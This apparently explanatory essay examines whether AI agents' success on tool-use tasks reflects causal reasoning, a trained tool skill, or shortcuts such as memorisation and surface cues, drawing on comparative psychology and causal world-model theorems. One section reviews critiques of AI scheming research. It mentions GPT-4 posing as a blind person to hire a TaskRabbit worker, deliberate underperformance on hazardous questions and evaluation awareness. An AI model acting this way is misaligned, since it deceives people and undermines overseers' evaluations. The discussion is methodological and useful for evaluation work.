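# Explaining AI agents' success on tool-use tasks: causal reasoning, special skill or something simpler

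## What an agent's success can mean

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it acts, sees the result, and acts again until a task ends. Companies use agents to write software, search the web, answer customers and repair computer systems. Evaluators test agents on similar tasks and count the successes. Readers often infer an ability from the results, for example that an agent that repairs a broken server must understand servers. Such a claim is called an attribution because it explains the success by a particular capability. Attributions are hard to check because the same repair can come from reasoning about causes, from a skill that works only with tools, or simply from a remembered answer.

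There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses independent work on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses a language model that directs its own process and tool use. Both are compatible with a loop of acting and observing, on which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) bases its textbook definition.

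### A failing web service

An operator might ask an agent to restore a small online shop's payment service that has stopped responding, and give it one tool to read the service's log, one to edit its configuration file, and one to restart it. The language model inside the agent only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that contains the tool's name and the values the tool needs. The software around the model is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. It extracts the request, runs the command on the server, and adds the result to the model's next input. It also writes the initial prompt, keeps notes between steps, and may retry after an error. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

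In a successful run, the agent makes four calls. The first reads the log, which shows that the payment service opened port 8008 at start-up (a port is a numbered channel on which a program accepts connections). The log also shows that the shop's gateway, which forwards customers' requests, has since tried port 8080 and received the reply "connection refused". The second call sets the port in the configuration file to 8080. Customers still get errors because the service reads that file only when it starts, so the third call restarts the service. The fourth reads the log again, where payments now appear, and the model writes a closing message that ends the loop. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces this alternation of thought, action and observation to ReAct, a prompting method from 2022.

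A tool-use evaluation turns such a job into a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as the job with its success criteria, a trial as one attempt, a transcript as the full record of an attempt, and an outcome as the state of the environment at the end. A grader scores the transcript, the outcome or both. For the payment service, one grader might check that the agent called the edit tool with the value 8080, while another might send a test payment and wait for a reply. Hu and colleagues describe a shift in the field from the first kind of check to the second, but neither kind records why the agent did what it did.

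*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides a real counterpart of the example. It contains 90 failures in live server clusters, including a service with a misconfigured network port. Agents submit a written diagnosis and then attempt the repair. A language model grades the diagnosis against a checklist of nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system healthy. Across the pairings of agent and model in the study, success ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% for diagnosis and from 40.4% to 78.5% for repair. If both rates cover the same runs, the pairing with the best repair rate therefore fixed at least 5.9% of failures without passing the diagnosis. Grading error could account for much of that gap, since the grader disagreed with a human expert on 5 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Still, an agent can repair a failure without correctly identifying its cause,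 just as restarting a stuck program often works for people who don't know why it stuck.

### Performance and capability

Performance is an agent's result in a test, such as the proportion of trials in which it restored the service with a particular scaffold. Capability is what the system can do under stated conditions, including on tasks that nobody has run. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the definition from Harding and Sharadin (2024), who say that a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because the definition does not assume that the system has a will. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) takes a model to be "trying" when its output is best described as aiming at the task.

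*Just aware enough* (2026) picks out three features of the definition. Reliability excludes one-off successes. Separating competence from performance means that an agent can be competent even when outside constraints spoil an attempt. Non-coincidence excludes successes that come from memorised answers or from gaming the test. This third feature causes most of the trouble with agents, because a memorised answer can be extremely reliable.

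Performance can be a misleading sign of capability, whether an agent succeeds or fails. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of one student who passes by cheating, without the knowledge being tested, and another who has the knowledge but fails from anxiety. The payment agent could fail like the second student if it identified the incorrect port but misplaced a quotation mark in the tool call, so that the edit never happened.

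A model's measured performance also changes when only the test changes. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR introduced a new task suite and new evaluation software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. On the new suite, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. That is a striking rise in performance, but the estimates don't show what caused it.

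Repeating a task helps show whether an agent succeeded by luck. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials passes three in a row only about 42% of the time. An agent that stumbles on the right fix in a quarter of its trials would pass three in a row less than 2% of the time, so repeated trials reveal luck fairly quickly. They don't detect a shortcut, which is a cue or route that yields the right result every time without the ability the task was meant to require.

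Comparative psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call it a many-to-one mapping problem because several cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour. New Caledonian crows, for instance, hold barbed leaf tools the right way round, with the hooks facing back from the tip. *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?* gives two possible explanations. The crows may have something like a human understanding of hooks, or they may have learned by trial and error which grip brings food. The payment agent's four calls are ambiguous in the same way. Their transcript would look the same whether the model had worked out that the service reads its configuration at start-up or had merely seen "edit, then restart" many times.

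### Three families of explanation

General causal reasoning means using a representation of what causes what to predict the effects of actions, across many kinds of problem. If the agent reasons this way, it represents the port setting as determining where the service listens, and the restart as putting a new setting into force. It could therefore predict results it has never observed, such as that a restart without an edit would leave the fault in place, or that changing the gateway's port to 8008 would work as well as changing the service's. The same ability would also help with unrelated problems, such as a blocked drain or a late delivery.

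A special tool-use capability is skill at choosing and sequencing tools that does not carry over to the same problems posed in another form. Developers train for something close to it. Hu and colleagues describe supervised training that teaches a model the syntax and logic of tool use, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that teaches it when a tool call is worth making. An agent with this skill might read the log first, fill in the edit correctly, restart, and check the result, even on services it has never seen. The skill would not help it answer a question about a printed copy of the log, such as what a restart alone would achieve.

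Simpler explanations require neither capability. The best known is contamination, where test problems or their answers appear in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents sometimes produced correct outputs for tasks whose critical tools were missing. In 91 of 100 such cases checked manually, the agent went straight to a final answer without calling any required tool. The model may have memorised the answers, since the tasks came from public datasets, or it may have been able to work them out without the tools.

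Reliance on surface cues is harder to spot, because it can develop alongside real competence. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning on factual questions learned to use web search, and its accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% in 30 training steps. Over the same steps, the agent came to associate an irrelevant cue with searching, and the association carried over to mathematics problems. No such association formed for a Python tool that the agent had failed to master. A rising score therefore does not guarantee that the agent acts for the right reason. The words "connection refused" could be a similar trigger for the payment agent.

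Habits of format can also be mistaken for judgement. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audited six models on five benchmarks of image tasks and found that models often called a tool without making causal use of what it returned. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows a database query returns. This habit happened to avoid a defect in the test software, and much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared once an engineer fixed the defect.

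An agent's success can also come from its scaffold. If the payment agent's prompt contains the sentence "always restart after an edit", the key piece of causal knowledge belongs to the programmer who wrote it. Van Duijn and colleagues mention a case from the cooperative card game Hanabi, where added steps for explicit reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. It is fair to credit the whole system with that ability, but not the bare model. A scaffold can even operate without a model. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on server faults, including a rule-based "Runbook" that contains no language model. The other simple explanations for success are scoring flaws and luck. It is disputed whether an evaluator should presume one of these simpler explanations until the evidence requires a richer one.

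More than one family can explain the same agent's success. An agent may recall the standard fix for a port error, carry it out with a trained routine for editing and restarting, and reason about causes only if the fix fails. The mix can also differ between tasks in the same benchmark, so one average score can cover successes with different explanations. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* found a similar pattern, in which a minority of well-calibrated cases accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. It makes more sense to ask how much each process contributes, and on which tasks, than to look for a single explanation.

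### What each family predicts

The explanations agree about the original task and disagree about altered versions of it. Four alterations to the payment service bring this out:

- The tools get new names, with accurate descriptions.
- The edit tool keeps its name but now adds the number it receives to the present port, so that entering 8080 produces 16088.
- The agent gets the log and the configuration as text, without tools, and must name the right change and predict what a restart alone would do.
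- The phrase "connection refused" disappears from the log, though both port numbers remain.

| Alteration | General causal reasoning | Special tool-use capability | Simpler explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools renamed | Success holds | Success holds if training covered unfamiliar tools, and drops otherwise | Success drops if the old names triggered a remembered sequence |
| Effect changed, name kept | First attempt fails; the agent sees 16088 in the log, infers the addition and enters −8008 | The agent tends to repeat the usual edit, and recovers only if its retrying habits happen to help | The agent repeats the usual sequence and fails |
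| Same problem without tools | Both answers are correct | Answers are clearly worse than the agent's work with tools | A remembered fix may survive, but the prediction about the restart fails; any help from the scaffold is gone |
| Usual cue removed | Success holds, perhaps after more reading of the log | Success mostly holds, since the skill includes gathering information | Success collapses if the phrase was the trigger |

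These are tendencies, and no single row is decisive. The version without tools separates general reasoning from a special skill most directly, but it also prevents the agent from trying something and seeing the result, so a lower score there may reflect the lost feedback. Scoring flaws can affect any row. A grader that checks only whether the agent called "edit" and then "restart" would pass the agent in the second row while the shop stayed offline. Similarly, a scaffold with the right instruction in its prompt could let a weak model succeed in the first and last rows. Evaluators have to inspect the grader and the scaffold directly.

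### What depends on the answer

Suppose the shop's owner lets the agent work overnight without supervision. One night the log again contains "connection refused", but this time the payment service has crashed because it ran out of memory, and its port setting is correct. Two agents with the same score on the original test would now act differently. One that reasons about causes would leave the setting alone, while one that responds to the phrase would change a working configuration and add a second fault.

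Van Duijn and colleagues describe a failure of this type in simpler models that Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly on ordinary routes, and their performance collapsed when the researchers inserted valid but unlikely detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions contained impossible streets.

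In SREGym, where server-repair agents face one failure scenario at a time, repair rates reach 78.5%. In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, about sixty overlapping faults arrive within an hour without announcement, and the best of the ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents there often grouped the alerts correctly and found the faulty component, but they almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. The two numbers are on different scales, and the second test imposes severe time pressure, with each fault lasting only four to twelve minutes. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that agents lack causal understanding, but good evidence that success on separate incidents does not justify expecting success on a continuous shift.

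Misjudging what an agent's success shows, in either direction, is more serious when safety decisions depend on it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that safety work needs estimates of capability because evaluators cannot observe most capabilities directly and must infer them from varied performance. An evaluator who overestimates an agent may approve it for work it will do badly, while one who wrongly attributes a successful computer break-in to memory may release a system that can break into targets it has never seen.

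## Which explanation should be presumed

An evaluator who has only seen the payment agent succeed might, as a rule, presume that it used a remembered fix or a trained routine until a further test produces a result that neither can explain. Psychologists have argued about this rule for animals since the 1890s, and much of today's dispute about AI systems repeats their arguments.

### Morgan's canon

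The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog first did this by accident and then learned to repeat it. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches. Morgan argued against such conclusions in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). His principle, later called Morgan's canon, was never to explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if one "lower in the psychological scale" could account for it. Reasoning is higher on that scale than learning by trial and error.

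Morgan's canon doesn't rule out that animals reason. It allows a higher explanation when there is appropriate evidence for it. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* cites the 1903 edition of Morgan's book for this qualification. On this reading, four successful tool calls would not be enough to credit the payment agent with causal reasoning, but a correct forecast of what a restart alone would achieve might be.

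Many later writers read the canon as a case of Ockham's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest explanation when all else is equal. Morgan had already rejected that reading. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes his warning that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour was usually one that credits it with human thinking, for example, that the dog wants to get out and knows how latches work. He preferred explanations based on lower faculties because higher faculties evolve from lower ones and so should be rarer in nature.

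An explanation of an agent's success can be longer and have more parts than another and still be true. For example, an agent may have succeeded because an error message triggered its recall of a forum post and the scaffold repaired a malformed call, even though "it understood the server" is a shorter explanation.

Fitzpatrick distinguishes several versions of the canon now in use. Some behaviourists of the early twentieth century read it as a ban on all mental explanations of animal behaviour. Under a milder version, which he calls conservative, researchers should accept the lowest explanation that fits the data. Under a restraining version, they should only withhold the higher explanation while a lower one remains available. The canon also serves purely as a warning to students. Morgan himself wavered between the conservative and restraining versions. For the payment agent, a conservative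 evaluator would report that it followed a remembered sequence, while a restrained one would report that the cause of its success is unknown. Only the conservative report implies that the agent will fail on unfamiliar faults, and nobody has evidence for that yet.

### The case for presuming the lower process

The best-known cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse that amazed crowds in the early twentieth century by stamping out the answers to sums. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recounts that his trainer was unknowingly cueing him by breathing out when Hans should respond. Testing Hans on more sums with the same trainer would only have strengthened the mistaken belief that he could do arithmetic.

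Agents can pick up cues of this kind from their tools. If the edit tool in the payment test returned an error for every port number except 8080, an agent could pass every trial by trying each number in the log, without knowing what a port is. The test's designer, like the trainer, would be supplying the answer without realizing it.

People are also quick to see minds where there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes. Almost all the viewers described the shapes in human terms, such as fighting or chasing one another. Computer scientists call this tendency the ELIZA effect when it involves computers, after a 1960s program that people took for a therapist. An agent that writes "I should check the log first" before each step invites this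 reaction far more strongly than moving shapes do.

A third argument is that an explanation based on a common process is more likely at the outset than one based on a rare process. Associative learning, in which an animal comes to connect events or to repeat actions that brought rewards, appears in nearly all vertebrates and some invertebrates. Morgan's evolutionary reason doesn't apply to language models, so evidence about which processes are common in them has to come from studies of models. Some of that evidence favours the lower explanation. In the missing-tools study described earlier, for example, agents sometimes gave correct answers without the required tools, so an evaluator using public test questions has good reason to check early whether agents are answering from memory.

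### The case against

Fitzpatrick replies that the danger of over-attribution doesn't justify a preference for lower explanations, because an evaluator without decisive evidence can stay neutral. Under-attribution is also an error, and a standing preference for lower explanations makes it more likely. The philosopher Elliott Sober concluded that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

The preference for lower explanations can also hold research back. Karl von Frisch took decades to establish that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. Throughout that time, he could have accepted the lower explanation that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would then have missed the discovery. The preference risks circular reasoning too. If researchers credit association in every undecided case, association will look common, which will then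 seem to justify crediting it in the next case.

Defenders of the canon sometimes call the lower explanation the "null hypothesis", a statistical term that makes it sound more authoritative. In an experiment, the statistical null is the assumption that the factor under study makes no difference, and researchers have to reject it before they claim an effect. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argued in 2014 that sceptics about animal minds need to justify treating their hypothesis, rather than the optimistic one, as the default. The lower explanation and the statistical null can also be different hypotheses, as the payment agent shows. If an evaluator removes the phrase "connection refused" from half of the logs, the statistical null is that the removal leaves the success rate unchanged. Rejecting that null would support the *lower* explanation, that the agent depends on a surface cue.

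It is also unclear what makes one process lower than another. Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, lists nine definitions of a simple cognitive process. A process might count as simple, for example, because it is common among animals, evolved long ago, uses little energy, needs little experience or resembles human thought. These definitions conflict. Associative learning is simple in the sense that it is common among animals, but it often needs long experience, and reasoning may produce the same behaviour with much less.

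The payment agent raises the same difficulty. Recalling a fix takes little computation, but the model must have seen that fix in training. One general representation of how services load their settings would take more computation but cover thousands of services. Memory is therefore the simpler explanation if we measure simplicity by computation, though the general representation may be simpler if we count the separate facts the model needs.

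Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with a principle he calls evidentialism, under which researchers should endorse an explanation only if the evidence gives them reason to prefer it to its rivals, regardless of which is more sophisticated. Causal reasoning and a remembered sequence both predict the agent's four calls, so the calls give no reason to prefer either. This rule is more defensible than the canon, although it doesn't help researchers decide which rival to test first. They can use frequency to decide that case by case. If the repair comes from a public benchmark, memory is worth testing early. If the evaluator invented the software last week, the agent is unlikely to remember that exact fix, and a general habit of restarting after an edit becomes the more pressing rival.

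### Simplicity as a source of hypotheses

Voudouris gives simplicity a smaller role. It helps researchers think of explanations but gives them no reason to choose one over another. His main example is a 2020 report of tool use, in which Annette Fayet and colleagues described two sightings of Atlantic puffins that appeared to scratch themselves with sticks. Critics looking for a simpler explanation soon suggested that a puffin had been playing with a stick and scratched itself by accident, or that it had been collecting nest material. Both suggestions were worth pursuing, but their simplicity was not evidence for them, and defenders of tool use could answer that nest-building already requires much the same understanding of materials.

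In a second example, Johanni Brea and colleagues (2023) built two computer models of how jays and their relatives store food. One model chooses where to store food by replaying memories of past retrievals, and the other only raises or lowers its preference for a place after each success or failure. Both models could explain the results of 28 experiments. The simpler model was therefore a serious rival, and deciding between the two would take new experiments in which they predict different behaviour.

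Voudouris adds a practical reason to search for simpler rival explanations. Most measures of simplicity have a minimum, so this search has an end, unlike a search for more complex rivals. For the payment agent, the minimum is a script that enters 8080 and restarts the service whatever the log contains. If that script passes the test, passing it doesn't require diagnosis, though this wouldn't show that the agent works like the script. In a survey of 220 comparative psychologists, about half found Morgan's canon, or the distinction between association and cognition, useful for designing control experiments.

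### Whether reasoning and pattern matching exclude each other

People arguing over the canon usually assume that either association or cognition produced a behaviour, not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to doubt this. Researchers often define complex cognition as whatever simple conditioning can't explain, so the two are incompatible only by definition. Associative models have also become sophisticated enough to reproduce standard examples of cognition. And an animal might learn by association which events go together, then combine what it has learned in a way that deserves to be called causal understanding.

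The same objection weakens the familiar argument that a language model can't reason because it only matches patterns. A model does learn by adjusting itself to patterns in its training data, but this leaves open what it has learned. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss a clear case from Neel Nanda and colleagues (2022). Nanda's team trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network formed a general method of addition while it still held memorised answers, which kept spoiling its results on new sums until a later phase of training removed them. The same training process produced both the method and the memorised answers. Both can be called "pattern matching", so the phrase doesn't help an evaluator work out which of them produced a given answer.

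Evaluators can still test a narrower contrast. In the payment agent, the phrase "connection refused" may lead directly to an edit, or the agent may represent the fact that the service reads its settings only at start-up. Learned associations could underlie either process. The two differ when the phrase appears with a correct port setting, because a direct link would still produce the edit. In 2006, David Papineau and Cecilia Heyes similarly urged researchers to explain how animals do specific things and to stop asking whether animals have some general form of rationality.

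### Over-attribution in AI safety research

Some critics of AI testing have gone further than Morgan. According to Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Emily Bender, Alexander Koller, Gary Marcus and others hold that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless some feature of the system gives a theoretical reason to expect that ability. Such a feature could be a link between the system's words and the things they refer to, or a certain kind of symbolic representation.

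Rushing restates the rule in probabilities. For the payment agent, let H be the hypothesis that it can reason about causes, E a successful repair, and A the supporting feature, perhaps an internal representation of which settings affect which services. The rule then has four parts:

- Pr(H | E) = Pr(H). Success alone leaves the probability of the ability unchanged.
- Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | A). Success raises that probability if the feature is present.
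- Pr(H | not E, not A) < Pr(H | not A). Failure lowers it if the feature is absent.
- Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | E). The feature strengthens the evidence from a success.

Together these imply that Pr(A | not E) > Pr(A | E). An evaluator who followed the rule would therefore have to treat a failed repair as better evidence than a successful one for the feature, a representation that is supposed to make repairs possible. Suppose, for illustration, that with the feature the probability of the ability is 80% after a success and 60% after a failure, and that without the feature it is 40% and 20%. Success raises the probability in both cases, so the overall probability can stay at 50%, as the rule requires, only if success makes the feature less likely. Here the feature's probability would have to be 25% after a success and 75% after a failure.

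This is a strong argument against giving behaviour no weight. Rushing also rejects the softer rule that success is very weak evidence, because it usually leads to the same absurdity. That argument is less convincing, because his result allows exceptions, and one of them looks like an ordinary sceptic's position. Suppose that 10% of agents that succeed and 9% of those that fail have the feature, and that without it the probability of the ability is only 2% after a success and 1% after a failure. If the probabilities with the feature stay at 80% and 60%, the overall probability of the ability is about 10% after a success and 6% after a failure. Success is then weak evidence for both the ability and the feature, and the absurdity does not follow.

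Rushing proposes that evaluators list the possible causes of a behaviour, judge how probable each one is, and revise those judgements as results come in. If a remembered routine and causal reasoning would each repair the service nine times in ten, a repair makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't change the odds between the other two.

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, make a more practical criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those of humans. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Enthusiasm for this work collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found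 that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a request for an orange. He may simply have signed more or less at random until the treat arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in studies of scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites, and posed as a blind person. Later accounts often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing, which the model couldn't do.
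- **Missing controls.** In one experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to hazardous questions, and the models did so. The result fits strategic underperformance, but it fits ordinary obedience equally well.
- **Weak theory.** Many studies give a model two conflicting goals without settling in advance which response would count as scheming and which as following instructions.
- **Mentalistic language.** Models that can tell test transcripts from ordinary conversations earn the description "evaluation awareness". An image classifier can tell indoor from outdoor scenes, and nobody concludes that it knows where its own computer stands.

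The TaskRabbit story is also a claim about tool use, and it fails because the human who operated the tools supplied part of the plan. A claim about the payment agent could go wrong in all four ways. An evaluator might rely on one impressive transcript, never test a fault that produces the same error message but has a different cause, not say beforehand what an agent without causal reasoning would do, and then write that the agent "realised" the port was wrong.

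A researcher who worked on four of the criticised papers accepted much of this in a published reply, but argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential for claims about how often a model would misbehave, because the right instructions can produce almost any tendency. They are usually important for claims about capability, although one success can be enough if the model could not have achieved it without the capability. They matter least when testers are only looking for failures, because a single case refutes a claim such as "the model always follows its rules".

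If the payment agent deletes the shop's customer records once, that disproves a promise that it never would, whatever the cause. This point about failures is sound, but it doesn't help explain a success, because we still need to know whether the agent could have succeeded without the capability.

The reply firmly rejects the complaint about mentalistic language, arguing that words such as "belief" and "goal" suit the character a model plays and that papers would be much harder to follow without them. For tool use, a reasonable test is whether the word stands for a prediction about what the agent will do. "The agent believes the port is wrong" is harmless if it means the agent would leave the setting alone after reading a log in which both ports match.

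### Errors in the other direction

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways of underrating a language model. The first, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model that fails a test always lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. They name three kinds of obstacle that can hide an ability. The task may make an irrelevant extra demand. The model may have too little computation available while it answers, as when it gets a problem wrong when it answers immediately but solves it after writing out intermediate steps. Another process inside the model may also interfere, as the memorised answers did in the addition network.

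One of their examples is a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a change to one string of letters has to be carried over to another. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the test in 2024 with a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a Python interpreter, a tool that runs short programs. If so, the models may have failed because they lacked the tool.

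Giving the model the interpreter helps settle the question only if someone also reads the programs it writes. A program that counts positions removes the obstacle, but one that searches for the puzzle's rule may be doing the work the test was meant to measure.

A determined optimist can use this defence to blame every failure on some obstacle, just as a determined sceptic can credit every success to some shortcut. Any claim that an obstacle caused a failure therefore needs its own evidence. If the payment agent fails under a tight limit on how much text it may write, and an evaluator suspects that the limit is the cause, the evaluator should raise it and run the same faults again.

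The second error, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's method as incompetent because people don't work that way. Millière and Rathkopf's test is whether the method is general. An unfamiliar procedure for addition counts as competence if it handles new sums, which even a giant table of memorised sums can't do. They think human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but shouldn't be a requirement for every other system.

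Suppose the payment agent compares the shop's configuration with thousands of working ones and changes whatever looks unusual. If this method also repairs services the agent has never seen, the agent is competent at repair, and it would be chauvinism to deny that because no engineer would work this way. Whether the agent reasons about causes is a separate question. An agent with only this method could not predict the effect of a setting that appears in none of its examples.

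## What theorems say about success and causal models

An agent that could cope with every change an evaluator made to the payment service would very likely have a causal model of the service. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind make this intuition precise. The first covers agents that adapt to changes in their environment, and the second covers agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. In both cases, anyone who observed enough of the agent's choices could use them to reconstruct a model of its environment. However, the success that benchmarks measure falls far short of the theorems' conditions.

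### Causal graphs, interventions and regret

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the payment service, the number in the configuration file and the restart each have an arrow to the port where the service listens. That port and the gateway's port each have an arrow to payment success, and a failed connection has an arrow to the "connection refused" message in the log. A causal model adds the probability of each variable's values, given its direct causes.

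An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Payments usually work when the log doesn't contain "connection refused", but deleting the phrase from the log would not fix failing payments. In symbols, P(payments work | phrase absent) is high, but P(payments work | do(phrase absent)) is no higher than P(payments work). Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, count a model as causal if it distinguishes intervening from observing in this way.

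Regret is the shortfall from the best possible result. If restoring the service scores one point, and the best possible agent would restore it in 90% of trials while the payment agent restores it in 72%, the payment agent's regret is 0.18.

### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision from partial information and receives a score. An evaluator changes the environment through local interventions. A local intervention alters a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as setting a port number to 8080 or adding 10 to it. The evaluator can also mix interventions, applying each with some probability. The agent knows which intervention or mixture it faces but cannot retrain.

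The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its score, and that no single policy is best in every version of the environment. For almost all such environments, the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the score. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as those where a variable changes how widely scores vary but never their average.

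Real agents are not perfect, so a second version of the theorem allows a regret of up to δ under every mixture. The reconstructed probabilities are then wrong by at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly for small δ. The reconstructed graph may also lack some weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

An adviser's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose an adviser who cannot touch the server predicts whether payments will fail, and earns a point for being right. A wrong port setting doesn't always stop payments, because the gateway sometimes finds another route. The evaluator tells the adviser that the setting is wrong with probability q, and that otherwise an engineer is routing every payment by hand, so all of them go through. The evaluator then raises q from zero. If a perfect adviser switches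 from "go through" to "fail" at q = 0.625, the two predictions must be equally likely to be right at that point, so the probability of failure is 0.5. Payments fail only when the setting is wrong, so a wrong setting stops them with probability 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8. The proof uses switching points like this one to recover the whole model.

The first assumption excludes most of what tool-using agents do. In the server-repair benchmark SREGym, the theorem could in principle apply to written diagnoses, which leave the server unchanged, but not to repairs, which change it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that change the environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up, "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation", whose title claims this extension.

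### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with agents that act on their environment. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities, and a "world model" here is an approximate table of those probabilities.

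The agent receives goals made up of subgoals in a set order, such as reading the log and then eventually restarting the service. A goal may also offer several such sequences as alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. δ is a relative failure rate, so an agent that succeeds 72% of the time when 90% is possible has a δ of 0.2. The theorem also assumes the agent never chooses at random.

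Under these conditions, the agent's choices yield an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and for any n above 1 the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

In the proof, an evaluator offers the agent bets. Suppose that restarting the crashed payment service works with probability 0.7, and the evaluator wants to recover this number. The evaluator sets a goal that involves ten restarts, with the service back in its crashed state before each one. The agent can achieve the goal either by reading the log first and then having at most k restarts succeed, or by reading the configuration file first and then having more than k succeed. The choice of file only shows which bet the agent has taken.

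| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Read the configuration |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Read the configuration |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Read the log |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Read the log |

A perfect agent switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. Richens and colleagues use this estimate for their general bound, but their published algorithm subtracts half a success first, which would give 0.65. Ten tries are too few to show which is closer, because a perfect agent would switch at 7 for any true probability between about 0.645 and 0.74. An agent with a δ of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

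Longer goals give better estimates. A goal with ten restarts has a depth of 21, with one subgoal for the first action and two for each restart. For a perfect agent, the error bound at that depth is about 0.14. With a hundred restarts and a δ of 0.1, it falls to about 0.05. If the goals are long enough, the estimates can be good even for a very poor agent. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate over a hundred restarts has the same bound as a perfect agent over ten.

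The bound is much less informative about rare events. If one restart in a thousand corrupts the customer records, the bound for a hundred restarts and a δ of 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the probability of corruption. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that restarts can corrupt the records.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the algorithm can work even when the theorem gives no guarantee. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works. But these agents were built to learn a model and plan with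 it, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

The same paper proves that its result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so nobody could infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. An agent with no model of this kind could therefore get full marks on a benchmark that scores single tool calls.

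### Random choices and hidden states

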